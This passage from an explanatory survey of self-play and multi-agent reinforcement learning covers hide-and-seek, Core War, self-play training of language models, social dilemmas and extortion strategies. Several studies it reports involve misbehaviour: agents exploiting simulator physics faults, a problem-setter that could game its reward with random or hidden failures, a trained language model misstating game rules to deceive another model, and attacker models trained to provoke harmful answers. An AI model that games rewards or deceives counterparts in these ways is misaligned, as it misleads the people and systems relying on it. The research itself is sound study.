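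Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives the scale. Each team had one to three agents and a game lasted 240 moves, with the seekers frozen for the first 96 so that the hiders could prepare. Six phases followed one another:

| Phase | Games played so far | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From early on | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 2 | About 25 million | Hiders build forts out of boxes and walls |
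| 3 | About 100 million | Seekers push a ramp against the fort, climb up and jump in |
| 4 | About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| 5 | Almost 390 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the hiders |
| 6 | 458 million | Hiders lock the boxes in advance |

Each new strategy removes the reward for the one before. Once a fort keeps seekers out, running faster earns them nothing, and any seeker that happens to push a ramp in the right direction does better than the rest. The last strategy still works against the earlier ones, because a hider inside a good fort, with both ramps and boxes locked, should be safe from seekers that run, climb or ride. The sequence therefore doesn't cycle the way play in rock-paper-scissors does.

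Getting this far took a great deal of computation. Agents reached the fourth phase after a similar number of games with any batch size of at least 32,000 samples per update, but they never reached it within the allotted number of games when the batch size was 8,000 or 16,000.

### Skills and physics faults

The researchers had expected chasing, hiding and forts, and the use of ramps didn't surprise them, but "box surfing", in the fifth phase, did. It depends on a quirk of the simulator. Agents move by applying a force to their own bodies, and they can hold on to a box while standing on it, so they can drag it along with them. A person standing on a crate can't do this, because there is nothing to push against.

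Packt Hub lists three further faults that the agents exploited:

- Hiders got rid of ramps altogether by abusing the way the simulator handles contact between objects.
- Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves into the air.
- In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly, until the designers added a penalty for leaving the play area.

Agents are rewarded for these tricks just as they are for building a fort, because in each case they found something in the environment that their opponents couldn't counter. But the behaviours differ in how useful they are elsewhere. Moving a ramp to a wall and climbing it would work in a real yard, whereas surfing a box works only in this simulator. The expected strategies had all appeared by about 110 million games, so more than three quarters of the games came afterwards, when the agents were competing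 over a fault in the simulator's physics.

The hiders in that contest still learned the ordinary skill of locking the boxes. An arms race can continue after one side finds a flaw to exploit, if the other side can learn to block the exploit. If it can't, the designers have to step in, as they did with the hiders that ran away.

OpenAI also tested whether the agents had learned anything general. On a separate set of tests, it compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents rewarded for exploring unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on many of the tests. They could place boxes precisely when building a shelter, but couldn't apply this skill to a new task with only a little practice. OpenAI suspects that each skill was too closely tied to the game in which the agents had learned it.

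Outside researchers were divided about the result. Danny Lange of Unity Technologies told Quanta Magazine that the agents' tool use was impressive, while Wojciech Jaśkowski of the Swiss firm Nnaisense saw no new method after Dota and StarCraft. Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked whether such work trains agents for one niche or teaches them to solve new problems. OpenAI's own transfer tests indicated that the training mostly prepared agents for one niche.

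### Programs that fight over a computer's memory

A language model can also take part in an arms race without being trained, by writing the competitors. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Digital Red Queen* with Core War, a 1984 programming game in which players write short programs called warriors in a simple assembly language. The game places the warriors at random points in a shared memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and runs one instruction from each in turn. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash, for example by writing an invalid instruction where an opponent is about to execute one. The method is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

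In each round, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, repeatedly rewrites warriors, and a selection procedure keeps the better versions. To preserve variety, the procedure sorts warriors by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they touch, and keeps the best one of each kind. A warrior's score in a battle of $N$ warriors lasting $\mathcal{T}$ steps is

$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{\mathcal{T}}\frac{N}{\mathcal{T}}\cdot\frac{A_\tau}{\text{number of warriors still running}},$$

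where $A_\tau$ is 1 if the warrior is still running at step $\tau$ and 0 if not. In a duel, a warrior that kills its opponent halfway through scores 1.5 and the opponent 0.5. The winner of each round joins the opponents for the next.

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 warriors that people had written, breeding a separate program to beat each one. Together, these programs beat or tied 283 of the 294, or 96 percent, but on average each one alone beat or tied only 28 percent. The method can therefore nearly always find a program that beats or ties one known opponent, but that program typically loses to most of the others.

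Further rounds produced more general programs. In 96 runs, each started with a different human-written warrior, the latest champion could beat or tie a growing share of 317 human-written warriors as the rounds went on. One program that Kumar and colleagues picked out as an example beat 80 percent of the human-written warriors.

The champions of separate runs also became more alike in their results against each human-written warrior, although their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to insects and mammals evolving eyes separately. Some of the convergence may arise because any two programs that beat nearly every opponent have similar records, even if they win in different ways. The convergence was also weak enough that it showed up only in statistics over many runs, and on the fitted trend, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

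Kumar and colleagues directly measured how training against past opponents affects cycling by counting every set of three champions that beat one another in a cycle. The number of these cycles fell by 77 percent when each new warrior had to face up to ten previous champions instead of only the last one.

If every champion beat all its predecessors, no cycle could exist, because the newest of any three would beat the other two. The fall in cycles therefore mostly measures how often the search succeeded at its task of beating earlier champions. Generality against human warriors is a separate matter, and it rose with every length of history tested, including a history of one. The human warriors were not written to beat these particular champions, so the test gives little evidence of how exploitable the champions are.

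### Language models that play games against themselves

Researchers hope that self-play can teach language models to reason without problems and answers prepared by people. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained small open models this way on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, all zero-sum. At each turn, the model wrote out its reasoning and then a move. The researchers then tested the models on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, that were not used in training. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

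| Model | Before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training on Kuhn poker alone, a game with three cards, raised the first model's score to 43.4. Liu and colleagues had another language model label the trained model's reasoning. According to those labels, the trained model worked through cases one by one in 71 percent of its mathematics solutions and 72 percent of its games. It calculated expected values in 78 percent of games but only 28 percent of mathematics solutions, which is unsurprising because few of those problems call for it.

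The gains are large for the three base models, which had not yet been tuned to follow instructions or reason at length, and small for the two models that had. Self-play may therefore be drawing out abilities that ordinary tuning also draws out. The game results also suggest this. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, over the three training games and three new ones, the 4-billion-parameter base model won 19 percent of the time, the self-play version 60 percent, and the ordinary instruction-tuned version 58 percent. Even if self-play only draws out the same abilities, it would still be useful, because the self-play model reached this level without any human-written problems.

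### Why the update can cancel out

One network plays both sides in this kind of training, and that creates a problem that two separate networks don't have. Let $g_0$ be the change to the network that would make the first player's outputs more likely, and $g_1$ the change that would make the second player's more likely. If the first player's reward is $R$, the second player's is $-R$, and the basic update from one game is

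$$R\,g_0+(-R)\,g_1=R\,(g_0-g_1).$$

If a single output is used as both sides' move, then $g_0=g_1$ and the update is zero, because the winner's reward raises the output's probability by exactly as much as the loser's penalty lowers it.

Suppose one model plays both the matcher and the mismatcher in matching pennies, and isn't told which it is. When both coins show heads, the updates from the two roles cancel. When the matcher shows heads and the mismatcher tails, the matcher loses, so the update favours tails. The reverse result favours heads. These two results are equally likely because the same policy makes both choices, so their updates also cancel on average. The model could therefore show heads every time, and training would not push it to change.

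SPIRAL avoids this by stating the player's role in the prompt and crediting each output only with that player's reward, so the network can learn a different policy for each role. But one role may still have an advantage. If the first player in tic-tac-toe wins 70 percent of games and loses the rest, its average reward is 0.4, and many of its moves get credit that belongs to moving first. The usual correction is to subtract the average reward, but an average over both players stays near zero because their rewards always sum to zero, so subtracting it doesn't remove the first player's advantage.

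Liu and colleagues keep a separate running average for each role in each game. In the tic-tac-toe example, a win would count as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. When they left this out, the model's written reasoning shrank early in training from around 2,000 characters to almost nothing, until it was only naming a move. Its score on general reasoning fell from 44 to 40 percent. With the separate averages, the score rose from 40 to 47 percent.

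### How a problem-setter can win without teaching

In another kind of self-play, one side sets problems and the other solves them. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this to programming, with a single 32-billion-parameter model playing both roles. As the setter, the model puts a bug into a real codebase and weakens the tests so that they no longer catch it. As the solver, it sees what the original tests required and tries to repair the code. Some failed repairs become new problems. Training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The model stayed ahead of one trained on problems prepared by people.

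The solver earns 1 for a successful repair and −1 for a failure. The setter's reward depends on the share $s$ of attempts, usually eight, that succeed:

$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the bug is invalid,}\\ -0.8 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1,\\ 1-1.8\,s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The setter should therefore aim for bugs that are hard but not impossible. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, its expected reward for a valid bug is

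$$1-1.8\,p-1.8\,(1-p)^8,$$

where the last term is the risk that all eight attempts fail. This is highest when $p$ is about 0.26. (Wei and colleagues put the best rate at around 0.2.)

The formula can reward the setter even when the solver has nothing to learn. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues describe how a clever enough setter could exploit this. It could write a test that ignores the code and passes at random about a quarter of the time. If the rules forbid random tests, it could derive a random-looking result from the exact text of the solver's code, so that the same code always gets the same result. If the setter may not touch the tests, it could hide a random failure in the program and scramble the codebase so thoroughly that the solver can't find it. In all these cases, the setter gets close to its maximum reward indefinitely, and the solver can do nothing to improve.

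A setter with fewer options could still choose one kind of problem and change only one setting. Suppose it chains together small tasks, all of which the solver must get right, and the solver succeeds at each 90 percent of the time. A chain of 13 gives an overall success rate of about 25 percent. If the solver improves to 95 percent per task, the setter can lengthen the chain to 27 tasks and bring the overall rate back to about 25 percent. The solver gets better at one narrow skill, on which it will run out of room to improve, and doesn't practise any other kind of problem.

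Wei and colleagues observed neither strategy, but they did see a simpler problem. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the setter made trivial one-line changes, such as turning a 0 into a 1, and the solver learned less. They got better results by telling the setter to delete large pieces of code or undo old improvements recorded in the project's history. They recommend having the setter work from varied real code and limiting how far training moves it from its original instructions. More thorough self-play could bring the setter closer to a strategy that stops the solver from learning, whereas in Go or chess it should bring a program closer to perfect play.

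### Old problems in new words

A setter can also gradually start repeating itself. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found this in R-Zero, an earlier system in which one model writes mathematics questions and another answers them. The setter gets the highest reward when half of the solver's answers to a question agree, and it is penalised for questions that share wording with others in the same batch. R-Zero has no answer key, so it trains the solver towards the solver's own most common answer.

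With a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. The fall was smaller with an 8-billion-parameter model. The setter's penalty for repetition fell throughout, so by that measure its questions were becoming more varied.

The penalty didn't stop the setter from repeating questions, for two reasons. It covered only the current batch, so the setter could reuse questions from earlier rounds. It also compared only wording, so a puzzle about counting chickens and rabbits by their legs counted as different from one about counting vehicles by their wheels. The share of questions equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71 to 84 percent, according to judgments by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

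Li and colleagues' own system, R-Diverse, translates each question into a short program that would solve it, replacing names such as "apples" with plain variables. It compares these programs and penalizes questions that resemble any in a memory of past rounds. It also reuses some old questions to train the solver. The share of repeated questions fell from 59 to 53 percent, and the mathematics score rose in every round, reaching 52.6 after five. Without the memory, the score reached 49.6.

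To check for real progress, Li and colleagues kept 200 questions from each round. The original model solved 47.5 percent of the first round's questions and 39 percent of the fifth's, so the questions had become harder. The final solver solved 60.5 percent of the first round's, so it hadn't forgotten how to answer them. With 200 questions, each figure could easily be off by 3 or 4 points, but the pattern across rounds is fairly consistent, and a race that cycled without progress would not produce it.

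Repetition may not be the whole explanation for R-Zero's decline. As questions get harder, the most common answer is more often wrong, and training on wrong answers would also make the solver worse. Five rounds is also a short run, and R-Diverse could still stall later.

### Why some races stall

A race seems to stall when one side can keep its reward without doing anything new. In hide-and-seek, the seekers needed a new strategy because chasing stopped working once the hiders had forts. R-Zero's setter could keep its reward by rewording an old puzzle. A policy that trains against a fixed opponent can also keep its reward by repeating itself, once it has found a fault in that opponent.

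SPIRAL included this last case. When the model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite instead of itself, its win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 percent, but its reasoning scores levelled off below those from self-play. Training against an opponent that moved at random made the model collapse. The self-play model also kept winning between 50 and 53 percent of games against its version from 16 steps earlier, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of continued learning. This is weak evidence, because the agent in the disc game does about as well while cycling through the same strategies. The benchmark scores are better evidence that the model was improving.

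Competition may matter less than these accounts suggest. Wei and colleagues tried rewarding the setter for any valid bug, regardless of how often the solver could fix it, and performance hardly changed. They think a success rate based on a few attempts is too noisy to teach the setter much. Yet a model that only repaired bugs left over from earlier self-play did worse than one that kept producing new ones, and a model that only wrote bugs got worse at repairing them. In that system, the benefit apparently came from practising both jobs on a steady supply of new problems in real code, and little of it came from the setter trying to outwit the solver.

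Hide-and-seek had no such outside supply, so everything new came from the opponents and the objects in the arena. The race could last only as long as the agents had something useful left to discover there. A race can last longer in a richer environment, but the agents also have more faults to find.

### Attackers and defenders

Safety training for language models is an arms race when developers patch a model against the latest harmful prompts and attackers write new ones. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains an attacker and a defender together, the attacker to provoke harmful answers and the defender to respond safely. The attacks were more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, and the defender was more robust than one trained against a fixed attacker.

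This fits the other results, since each side loses its reward when the other adapts. But the nine-round KataGo defender also beat the adversaries it had trained against, so the harder test for a language model is to train a new attacker against the finished defender.

Defenders can also win easily, without learning much, by refusing every request. To prevent this, trainers have to reward them for answering harmless requests helpfully too, including requests that look suspicious.

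## How agents learn to take from each other when interests partly agree

In mixed-motive games, such as negotiations over a sale, naive learners often get less than they could have, even though nobody trained them to do harm.

### Why naive learners stop cooperating

The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, scored in points instead of prison sentences and repeated for many rounds. In each round a player earns:

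| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose one player cooperates with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, and neither reacts to earlier rounds. The first player's average payoff is

$$3pq+5(1-p)q+(1-p)(1-q)=1+4q-p-pq.$$

Its slope with respect to $p$ is $-(1+q)$, which is negative whatever the other player does, so a naive learner always shifts towards defecting. Two players who each cooperate 90 percent of the time earn 2.89 points per round. If both repeatedly follow their slopes with a step size of 0.01, after 64 steps they always defect and earn 1 point. Each would gain at least 3 points per round if the other went back to cooperating, but a learner that treats the other player as fixed can't account for this. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, so the players stay there instead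 of circling as they do in matching pennies.

Repeating the game makes a better equilibrium possible. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Defecting once against it gains 2 points now but loses 3 in the next round, so cooperating every round is the best response if points in the next round count for at least two thirds as much as points now. But defecting is still best against a partner who doesn't respond to one's moves, and an untrained partner barely responds. A naive learner also has little reason to learn to retaliate, because much of the benefit comes from changing what the other player learns, which a naive learner doesn't take into account.

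### Learning how to cooperate or defect

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating and defecting are equally easy. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies two games in which agents have to learn how to cooperate and how to defect.

In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and the apples grow back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples alone. Leibo and colleagues trained naive learners for 40 million steps under different settings. The agents fired often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit kept the rival away for longer. When apples were very plentiful, the agents had no reason to fire, since one agent couldn't have collected them all.

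In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a third agent, the prey. Each wolf near the prey when it is caught gets a reward, which is larger if both wolves are there. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when a wolf could share in it from further away.

When Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, the agents became more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so a theory based only on payoffs would not predict this difference. The researchers explain that hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Extra capacity helped with whichever behaviour was harder to learn, so these results don't support a general rule that more capable agents exploit each other more.

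### Better players, smaller harvests

Learning can also leave a whole group worse off. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put naive learners in a larger orchard where apples grow back only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot has a 10 percent chance of regrowing an apple if there are more than four apples within two squares, and a 1 percent chance if there are one or two. If there are none, nothing regrows there until the next episode. An agent can use a beam to remove another agent for 25 steps.

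A single agent learned to harvest sustainably. A group went through three phases:

- **Up to about 900 episodes:** the agents wandered about, learned where apples were dense, and stopped using the beam because it brought them nothing.
- **From about 900 to 1,500 episodes:** they harvested so efficiently that they had stripped the orchard halfway through an episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
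- **After about 1,500 episodes:** they learned to remove rivals from the game, first when apples were scarce and later when they were more plentiful. With fewer agents harvesting at once, the apples could grow back, and the total harvest rose slightly above its original level.

When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the orchard before the end of an episode. Conflict was therefore a crude way of conserving the orchard, but the agents fought too much. Late in training, an agent that used the beam earned more than one that didn't, however many others used it, so in equilibrium everybody used it. The group's total harvest would have been highest if seven agents had not.

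In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could use the beam. It kept the others out of a small territory, harvested there sustainably, and collected more apples than they did. When all the agents had beams, walls with a single entrance made it easier to keep others out and led to more unequal harvests. On a map where one walled area was richer than the rest, the first agent to learn to exclude others stayed ahead throughout training, partly because it had learned early rather than because its final policy was better.

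### Messages that mislead a team

Sharing information gives agents another way to gain from each other. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained teams of agents that exchange messages. The messages are lists of numbers whose meaning the agents work out during training. In two tasks, six agents explore a map and earn a point for each square they are the first to visit. In the third, 16 agents travel to separate destinations without colliding.

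After training a team to maximize its total reward, the researchers froze it and replaced one member with an agent that cared only about its own reward. Its update was

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j}\nabla_{\theta^n}\log\pi^j(a^j\mid z)\,A^n\right],$$

where $\theta^n$ is the selfish agent's network, $z$ is what all the agents observe, $A^n$ measures how much better than expected things went for the selfish agent, and the sum runs over every agent's action $a^j$. Because the others' actions depend on its messages, the update shows the selfish agent directly how to change those messages so that the others act in its favour. An agent that learned only from its own moves would have a harder task.

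The average returns per agent were:

| Task | Agent | Selfish agent silent | Selfish agent sends messages | After the team adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Selfish | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| | Others | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Exploring half the map | Selfish | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| | Others | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Finding destinations | Selfish | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |
| | Others | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

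Sending messages more than doubled the selfish agent's return in every task. In the exploring tasks, its gain was close to the five others' combined loss, as expected when agents divide a fixed number of squares. In the third task, the selfish agent gained 20 points while the 15 others together lost about 287.

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to take honest team members' messages and reconstruct what those members had observed. When they applied it to the selfish agent's messages, the reconstructions were false about which squares the agent had visited or where it was going. Nobody had instructed the selfish agent to deceive or rewarded it for harming the team. When they put it in a separate half of the map, where it didn't compete with the others for squares, its messages made no difference to any agent's return.

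Further training let the team recover almost completely, and the selfish agent then earned less than it had when silent. But the team had adapted to one particular liar, much as KataGo adapted to known attacks, so its recovery is limited evidence of a lasting defence. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides together to future work. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) proposes a defence for teams already in use, in which an agent considers its neighbours' observed actions as well as their messages.

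### Language models that learn to be greedy

Unlike a blank network, a language model has already learned about fairness and reciprocity from text, and its developers have usually trained it to be helpful. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) tested whether this prevents the drift to defection by training models on three two-player games of ten rounds each.

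One game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The moves are called A and B so that a model can't simply recognize the game. In another, the players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players can see all the values.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and conversation. Each player gets rock, paper or scissors and sees only its own hand. The players have ten coins to split, each worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If the requests total more than ten, each player gets coins in proportion to its request. The players see each other's hands after each round.

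| Requests | Player with winning hand | Player with losing hand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ask for all ten | 50 | 5 | 27.5 |
| Only the winning hand asks for coins | 100 | 0 | 50 |

In a single round, the player with the losing hand gains 5 points by asking for everything. Over many rounds, both players do much better if each gives way when it has the losing hand, but they must be honest about their hands and trust each other to give way in turn.

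Piche and colleagues trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves, rewarding each copy only for its own points. All of them ended up with the payoffs of greedy play in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model at first earned more than a pair of defectors would, then fell to that level. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly learned to earn more than greedy play would give them before they too became greedy. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told each other the truth about their hands and then both asked for all the coins.

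Next, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, to play Trust-and-Split against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. In results averaged over three runs, the small model began to exploit its opponent after about 50 training steps, and the gap between their rewards widened. One of its tactics was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In the example Piche and colleagues show, its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not whether the other player was lying.

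The same method worked against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial OpenAI model, after about 150 steps, but the researchers ran that experiment only once because of cost and limited access. Both victims were set to low reasoning effort and might have caught the false claim if they had reasoned for longer. As in the robot and KataGo experiments, the attacking model had practised against one fixed opponent, and the results don't show how well its tricks would work on others.

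### Rewarding reciprocity

Training both players to maximize their combined points produces cooperation, but the resulting policies aren't robust. In Trust-and-Split, models trained this way earned 49.9 points each when playing one another but only 17.5 against greedy models, which earned 50.6. A robust policy has to cooperate with partners that cooperate and stop cooperating with partners that don't.

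Piche and colleagues trained for this with Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque and colleagues had developed for smaller networks. It is a form of opponent shaping, which means acting to influence what another learner does. LOLA, an earlier method of this kind, is impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters.

An action's advantage is how much better the rest of the game goes after it than it would on average. Write $A^1_t$ for the agent's own advantage in round $t$ and $A^2_t$ for its partner's. Ordinary training reinforces the agent's action in proportion to $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment instead uses

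$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. The sum measures how well the agent has done recently. If it has done well, the extra term reinforces actions that help the partner, and if it has done badly, the extra term reinforces actions that hurt the partner.

Suppose that cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner. Ordinary training would discourage it. Take $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the values that Piche and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma. If the agent's only earlier advantage was +2, from the round before, cooperating gets a credit of

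$$-1+0.5\times0.9\times2\times(0.9\times2)=0.62,$$

so training makes it more likely. If the earlier advantage was −2, the credit is −2.62, and training discourages cooperating even more strongly than usual. The agent needs its partner's rewards to compute this during training, but not when it plays afterwards.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained models cooperated with each other and with a player that always cooperates. Against a player that always defects, they lost the first round and then defected too. In the other two games, the average points per round were:

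| Pairing | Dividing items | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator against defector | 68.3 against 141.7 | 17.5 against 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment models | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment against defector | 82.0 against 86.5 | 26.2 against 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment against cooperator | 134 against 102.7 | 44.9 against 37.1 |

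The models lost very little to defectors, but they took advantage of partners that always cooperate. Failed training runs explain part of this exploitation, since two of the eight runs in each of these two games ended in greedy play. If those two runs behaved exactly like a fixed defector when dividing items, the other six earned about 131 points against the cooperator's 114. The successful models therefore took more than an equal share from a partner that never retaliated, but much less than a defector would.

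In a harder test, the researchers froze the Advantage Alignment models and trained a new opponent against each, as they had done with GPT-OSS-120B. Over eight runs in Trust-and-Split, the new opponents found no way to exploit the frozen models and on average learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned the most against a partner that reciprocates. This is better evidence of robustness than good results against fixed players. However, all the opponents used the same naive learning method, and a different one might have found a weakness.

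Without the extra term, every run became greedy, even though the models still played half their games against stored older versions. Training against past opponents helps in zero-sum games, but it did not work here on its own because the older versions gave a selfish learner no lasting reason to cooperate. Keeping the term but removing the older versions also made the models greedy when dividing items.

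A simpler approach is to tell an untrained model to play tit-for-tat. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't lead to robust cooperation in the other two games. Advantage Alignment has not transferred easily to other models. When Piche and colleagues applied it to Olmo3 7B with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model wrote malformed answers.

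### Adversaries that sabotage themselves

Piche and colleagues also had to keep $\beta$ small. The extra term multiplies the two players' advantages, so it is positive when both are negative. With a large $\beta$, an agent could therefore earn credit by doing badly itself. Adversarial training has a similar problem whenever interests partly agree.

When players' interests partly agree, an adversary can hurt the victim by ruining the game for both of them, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. For example, two people carrying a table through a house might each earn 1 point if they both go left or both go right, and 0 if they choose differently. Either can also drop the table, which costs both of them 1 point. An adversary rewarded for the victim's losses will always drop the table. The victim then gets −1 whatever it does, so it learns nothing from playing against this adversary. Lauffer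 and colleagues call this self-sabotage and explain it using a small game with the same structure.

Under the rule that an adversary must be a best response to some possible partner, the adversary can't drop the table, because that is never the best move. It can still go right, because that is best with a partner who goes right. If the victim always goes left, the adversary will go right, and the victim learns not to depend on its partner going left. By choosing each side half the time, the victim gets an average of 0.5 with any partner who plays sensibly.

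Their method, Rational Policy Gradient, enforces this rule through the manipulator, the adversary's training partner. Let $\theta$ be the adversary's network, $\theta^M$ the manipulator's, $U$ the adversary's own reward and $O$ the damage to the victim. Leaving out the step sizes, the two updates are

$$\theta'=\theta+\nabla_\theta U(\theta,\theta^M),\qquad \theta^M\leftarrow\theta^M+\nabla_{\theta^M}O(\theta').$$

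The manipulator works out how its own behaviour will change what the adversary learns in its next step, and adjusts that behaviour so that the adversary does more damage. This is opponent shaping again, but here the manipulator steers the adversary to find the victim's weaknesses.

Lauffer and colleagues used the method to train agents as well as to attack them. In the coin-collecting game where partners can't see each other's positions, they compared ordinary adversarial training with two versions of their own. One looks for sensible partners with whom the victim does badly. The other looks for partners with whom the victim does badly but another agent does well. They then attacked the finished agents in both ways:

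| Agent's training | Reward in training | Attacked with partners it does badly with | Attacked with partners another agent does well with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rational, partners it does badly with | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Rational, partners another agent does well with | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The agent learned nothing from ordinary adversarial training because the adversary did not collect coins. Both rational versions of adversarial training made the agent much more robust than self-play did against the attack that self-play handles badly. With the second version, the agent lost little reward in training.

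Self-sabotage can also make a population look more varied than it is. One way to produce varied partners is to reward agents for doing well with themselves and badly with each other. In a simple Overcooked kitchen, agents trained this way scored 240 with themselves and 1.25 with others. They scored badly with others because they stood in front of the plates whenever they noticed an unfamiliar partner, not because they had learned incompatible ways to cook. With the rationality rule, they scored 240 both with themselves and with others, since that kitchen offers hardly any sensible strategies that clash.

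The method adds a manipulator for every agent, which made training about three times slower in these experiments. Its updates are noisy, so it needs large batches of games. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the adversaries end up playing rationally. Their larger experiments all used games in which the partners share a reward, so the evidence for games with real conflicts of interest comes from small payoff tables.

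In one of those tables, the game of chicken, the rationality rule still leaves the victim open to exploitation. Two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 10, and if both swerve, nobody gains or loses. Driving straight is the best response to someone who swerves, so the rule allows an adversary that always drives straight, and the victim learns to swerve every time. Swerving is the safest policy because it never loses more than 1 point, but any opponent who discovers that the victim always swerves can take a point from it in every game by driving straight.

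## Exploiting the way an opponent learns

In the game of chicken, driving straight every time can work very well against an opponent that learns, because after a few crashes the opponent starts to swerve. The driver gains only from this change in the opponent's behavior, so the same policy is terrible against someone who always drives straight too.

The adversaries that beat KataGo and the simulated robots trained against frozen victims, so they could exploit only faults the victims already had. If an agent keeps learning, an opponent can also exploit the agent's learning rule, even when the agent's current policy has no obvious weakness.

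### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that fix how the two players' scores relate, whatever the other player does. They used the same payoffs as Piche and colleagues. Let $s_X$ and $s_Y$ be the average scores per round of an extortioner and its victim. The extortioner can enforce

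$$s_X-1=\chi\,(s_Y-1),$$

where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and $\chi$ is the extortion factor. With a factor of 3, the extortioner gains three points above the mutual-defection payoff for every point the victim gains.

The extortioner needs to remember only the last round. One policy with a factor of 3 is:

| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change in its cooperation | $(s_X-1)-3(s_Y-1)$ for that round |
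|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column compares the chance of cooperating next with what the extortioner just did, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because a cooperation rate can't rise or fall for ever. The last column is 26 times the third, so it averages zero too, and that is the relation above with $\chi=3$. (Press and Dyson prove the general result with determinants.)

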